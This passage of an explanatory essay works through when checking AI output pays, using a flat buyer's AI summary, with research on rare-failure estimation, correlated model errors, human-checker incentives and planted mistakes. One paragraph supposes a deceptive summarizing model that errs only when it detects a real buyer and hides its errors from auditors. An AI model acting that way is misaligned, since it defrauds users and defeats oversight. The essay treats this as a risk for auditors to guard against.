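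The new cases also have to resemble the sample. If only 30 of the 300 buildings had conflicting surveys, finding no errors shows only that the error rate for such buildings is below about 10 per cent.

### Mistakes that a sample misses

Suppose one summary in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs £1 million. The average loss is then £100 per summary, so a £10 check that caught most of these mistakes and raised few false alarms would be well worth paying for. But a sample of 300 summaries has a 97 per cent chance of containing no such mistake. It would take about 30,000 summaries without one to show that the rate was below one in 10,000, and even then the average loss could be nearly £100 per summary.

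In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) ran into this problem with a small model that sometimes wrote insecure code for comparing secret keys. They had trained a second version to do this less often. In 2,000 attempts per version, they typically saw no failures from either, so they couldn't tell whether the training had worked. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to find out by counting failures.

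Their shortcut is to reverse the effect of the training and exaggerate it until failures are common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate they got by counting. But the shortcut requires access to the probabilities both versions give to each possible next word, which a flat buyer doesn't have. It also works only for a kind of failure somebody has already thought of.

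Deliberate deception is worse, because the sampled outputs may not represent the rest. Suppose the seller's agent sets up a model to summarize accurately except when a roof is about to fail and the reader seems to be a real buyer. An auditor could test it on 300,000 invented buildings and find nothing. Secretly sampling summaries that real buyers have already received helps, because the model can't treat those cases differently. But a deceptive system can also limit its errors to ones that are hard to spot, which lowers $d$ for both the auditor and the buyer.

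### Making a check cheaper or safer

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. A proof that software can verify is the extreme case, but a quotation with a page number is also quick to check. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had four models do six kinds of financial paperwork and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1 per cent. When the models just did the task, a person would have to review all of it, because nothing indicated which parts were doubtful. When the models also had to cite passages and state their confidence, a person would have to review 49 per cent, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 cases.

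Having the models recheck their own work brought the share down to 44 per cent, but took about twice as long and kept errors within the limit in only 16 cases. These averages don't show that in summaries of long documents, the models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones, so the flat buyer shouldn't use it to choose which claims to check.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail. If the clerk could fix only three quarters of the mistakes they caught, the saving on the original model would fall from £30 to £22.50, and the check would no longer pay. But the paper leaves out the possibility that a checker overturns correct output, so it makes checking look safer than it is.

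Mistakes that people can undo are cheaper. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that someone will later notice a mistake and fix it for £100. Then $L$ falls from £1,000 to £280, and the clerk's check saves only £8.40 per summary. But $L$ falls only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be fixed, and a buyer who has signed usually can't give the flat back.

Making false alarms reversible is often easier. The clerk did so much harm because every objection overturned the summary. If each objection instead led to a £20 phone call that settled the matter, the harm with the better model would fall from £19.60 to about 40p, and checking would again be worth its cost, by a little over £1.

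Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that choosing a second model from a different family made the errors less correlated but barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. For the flat buyer, calling a surveyor is probably a better check than asking another chatbot.

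Checkers who lack the skill have a low $d$ and a high $f$, and they may not know it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy, like the one at Google DeepMind, gave people only the cases where the AI was unsure. Also showing them the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

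### Why a better machine gets less careful inspection

So far, the person deciding whether to check has also borne the losses, but employees usually don't. Suppose a firm pays its clerk a bonus for each correct summary. Careful checking costs the clerk effort worth $c$ = £10 and, leaving false alarms aside, raises the chance of the bonus by $p \times d$. The clerk will check carefully only if the bonus is more than $c/(p\,d)$.

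| Summaries that are wrong | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile for the clerk |
|---|---|
| 5% | £333 |
| 1% | £1,667 |
| 0.1% | £16,667 |

The firm would have to pay this on almost every summary, because almost every summary is right whether or not the clerk checks it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe this problem in a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

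The check can still be worth doing for the firm, even though the clerk has no reason to do it properly. Suppose a missed mistake costs the firm £100,000 and false alarms cost almost nothing. Even if only one summary in 1,000 is wrong, a check saves £60 on average for £10 of effort. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm might rationally delay using the better AI, accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

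Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem doesn't depend on this kind of bonus. If pay depends only on how accurate the final work is, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Their solution is to plant mistakes and pay people for catching them. If the firm plants a mistake in 5 per cent of summaries and pays £333 for each one caught, checking is again just worth the clerk's effort. The firm then pays out only about £10 per summary, and that amount doesn't rise as the machine improves.

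The clerk mustn't be able to tell planted mistakes from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. They tested the scheme only in calculations that assume people respond to pay as the theory predicts.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so $d$ may fall as $p$ does. Fahn and Li describe evidence that people look less carefully once an algorithm has done a first check. If the clerk's catch rate halved when the better model arrived, the saving would be £6 per summary instead of £12. Planted mistakes might help here too, because the clerk would see errors more often.

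The flat buyer bears the loss personally, so needs no bonus to check. The buyer's lawyer, on a fixed fee, is in much the same position as the clerk.

### The flat buyer's afternoon

At one o'clock the buyer has a one-page summary, 400 pages of documents and four hours. The buyer first spends ten minutes having the model list every document and quote the passage behind each claim in the summary, and then has to choose what to check.

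Nobody has measured how often this model misreads building records, so the buyer guesses that each important claim has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose losing a good flat because of a false alarm would cost £4,000. The other figures in the table are also rough guesses.

| Check | Loss if wrong ($L$) | Caught ($d$) | False alarms ($f$) | Average gain | Minutes | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
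| Read both roof surveys | £20,000 | 90% | 2% | £824 | 15 | £55 |
| Phone own lawyer about the service charge formula | £3,000 | 90% | 1% | £97 | 15 | £6.50 |
| Compare the repair fund with the latest accounts | £2,000 | 90% | 1% | £52 | 10 | £5.20 |
| Search the minutes for votes on major works | £6,000 | 70% | 2% | £134 | 40 | £3.40 |
| Work out the service charge formula alone | £3,000 | 20% | 10% | −£350 | 30 | None |

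When time is short, the buyer should start with the checks that gain most per minute. Searching the meeting minutes gains more in total than the two checks above it, but ranks below them because it takes so long. If the buyer's time is worth 50p a minute, the first four checks are each worth more than the time they take. The last check does harm, because the buyer is more likely to misread the formula than to catch the model misreading it. The buyer has no pets, so can also skip checking the claim that the lease allows them.

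The 5 per cent is only a guess, but the case for the roof check doesn't depend on it much. Reading the surveys would be worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake were just half a per cent. Searching the minutes would stop being worthwhile if that chance fell to a little over 2 per cent.

The buyer would finish these four checks at about half past two. That leaves time to read about 120 more pages, which is the only way to find something that both the summary and the buyer's list of topics left out. The most recent minutes are a good place to start.

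But the buyer reads the surveys first and finds that one surveyor expects the roof to last twenty years and the other expects three. The summary had relied on the first. The buyer phones both surveyors, but neither answers, so with nothing else to go on, the buyer treats the two estimates as equally likely to be right. Compared with walking away, signing now is equally likely to lose the buyer £20,000 or gain them £4,000, which is an average loss of £8,000.

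So the buyer shouldn't sign at this price. The buyer can ask for a few more days to reach the surveyors, or for more than £8,000 off, and should let the flat go if the seller refuses both. If a surveyor rings back before five and explains the difference, the buyer should sign only if the chance of a failing roof is now below one in six and the other checks turn up nothing. If both surveys had found the roof sound, the buyer could have signed after the other checks, with about a half per cent chance of being wrong about the roof.

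### What the rule leaves out

Some people have a duty to make a decision themselves. A juror who copied a machine's verdict would be doing something wrong even if the machine were right more often than juries are. Huang and colleagues observe that when workers hand a task to AI, they remain responsible for it. $L$ can include the penalty for a mistake, but a duty to weigh the evidence oneself applies even when there is no mistake.

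The rule also gives equal weight to a loss the checker causes and a loss the checker fails to prevent, which many doctors apparently don't do. De Rooij and colleagues report that the calculated threshold for treating some kinds of suspected tuberculosis is around 2 to 3 per cent, while most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50 per cent. One possible reason is that doctors mind a death from unnecessary treatment more than a death from untreated disease. If that is a moral view and not a miscalculation, someone who shares it should give $M$ extra weight.

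Checking can also be useful when it finds no mistake. It may keep the checker's skills from fading, and it helps people understand what they are agreeing to. A buyer who has read the lease knows whom to call when the ceiling leaks, and can tell when the managing agent charges for something the lease doesn't allow. The table leaves out these benefits because it covers only the decision due at five o'clock.
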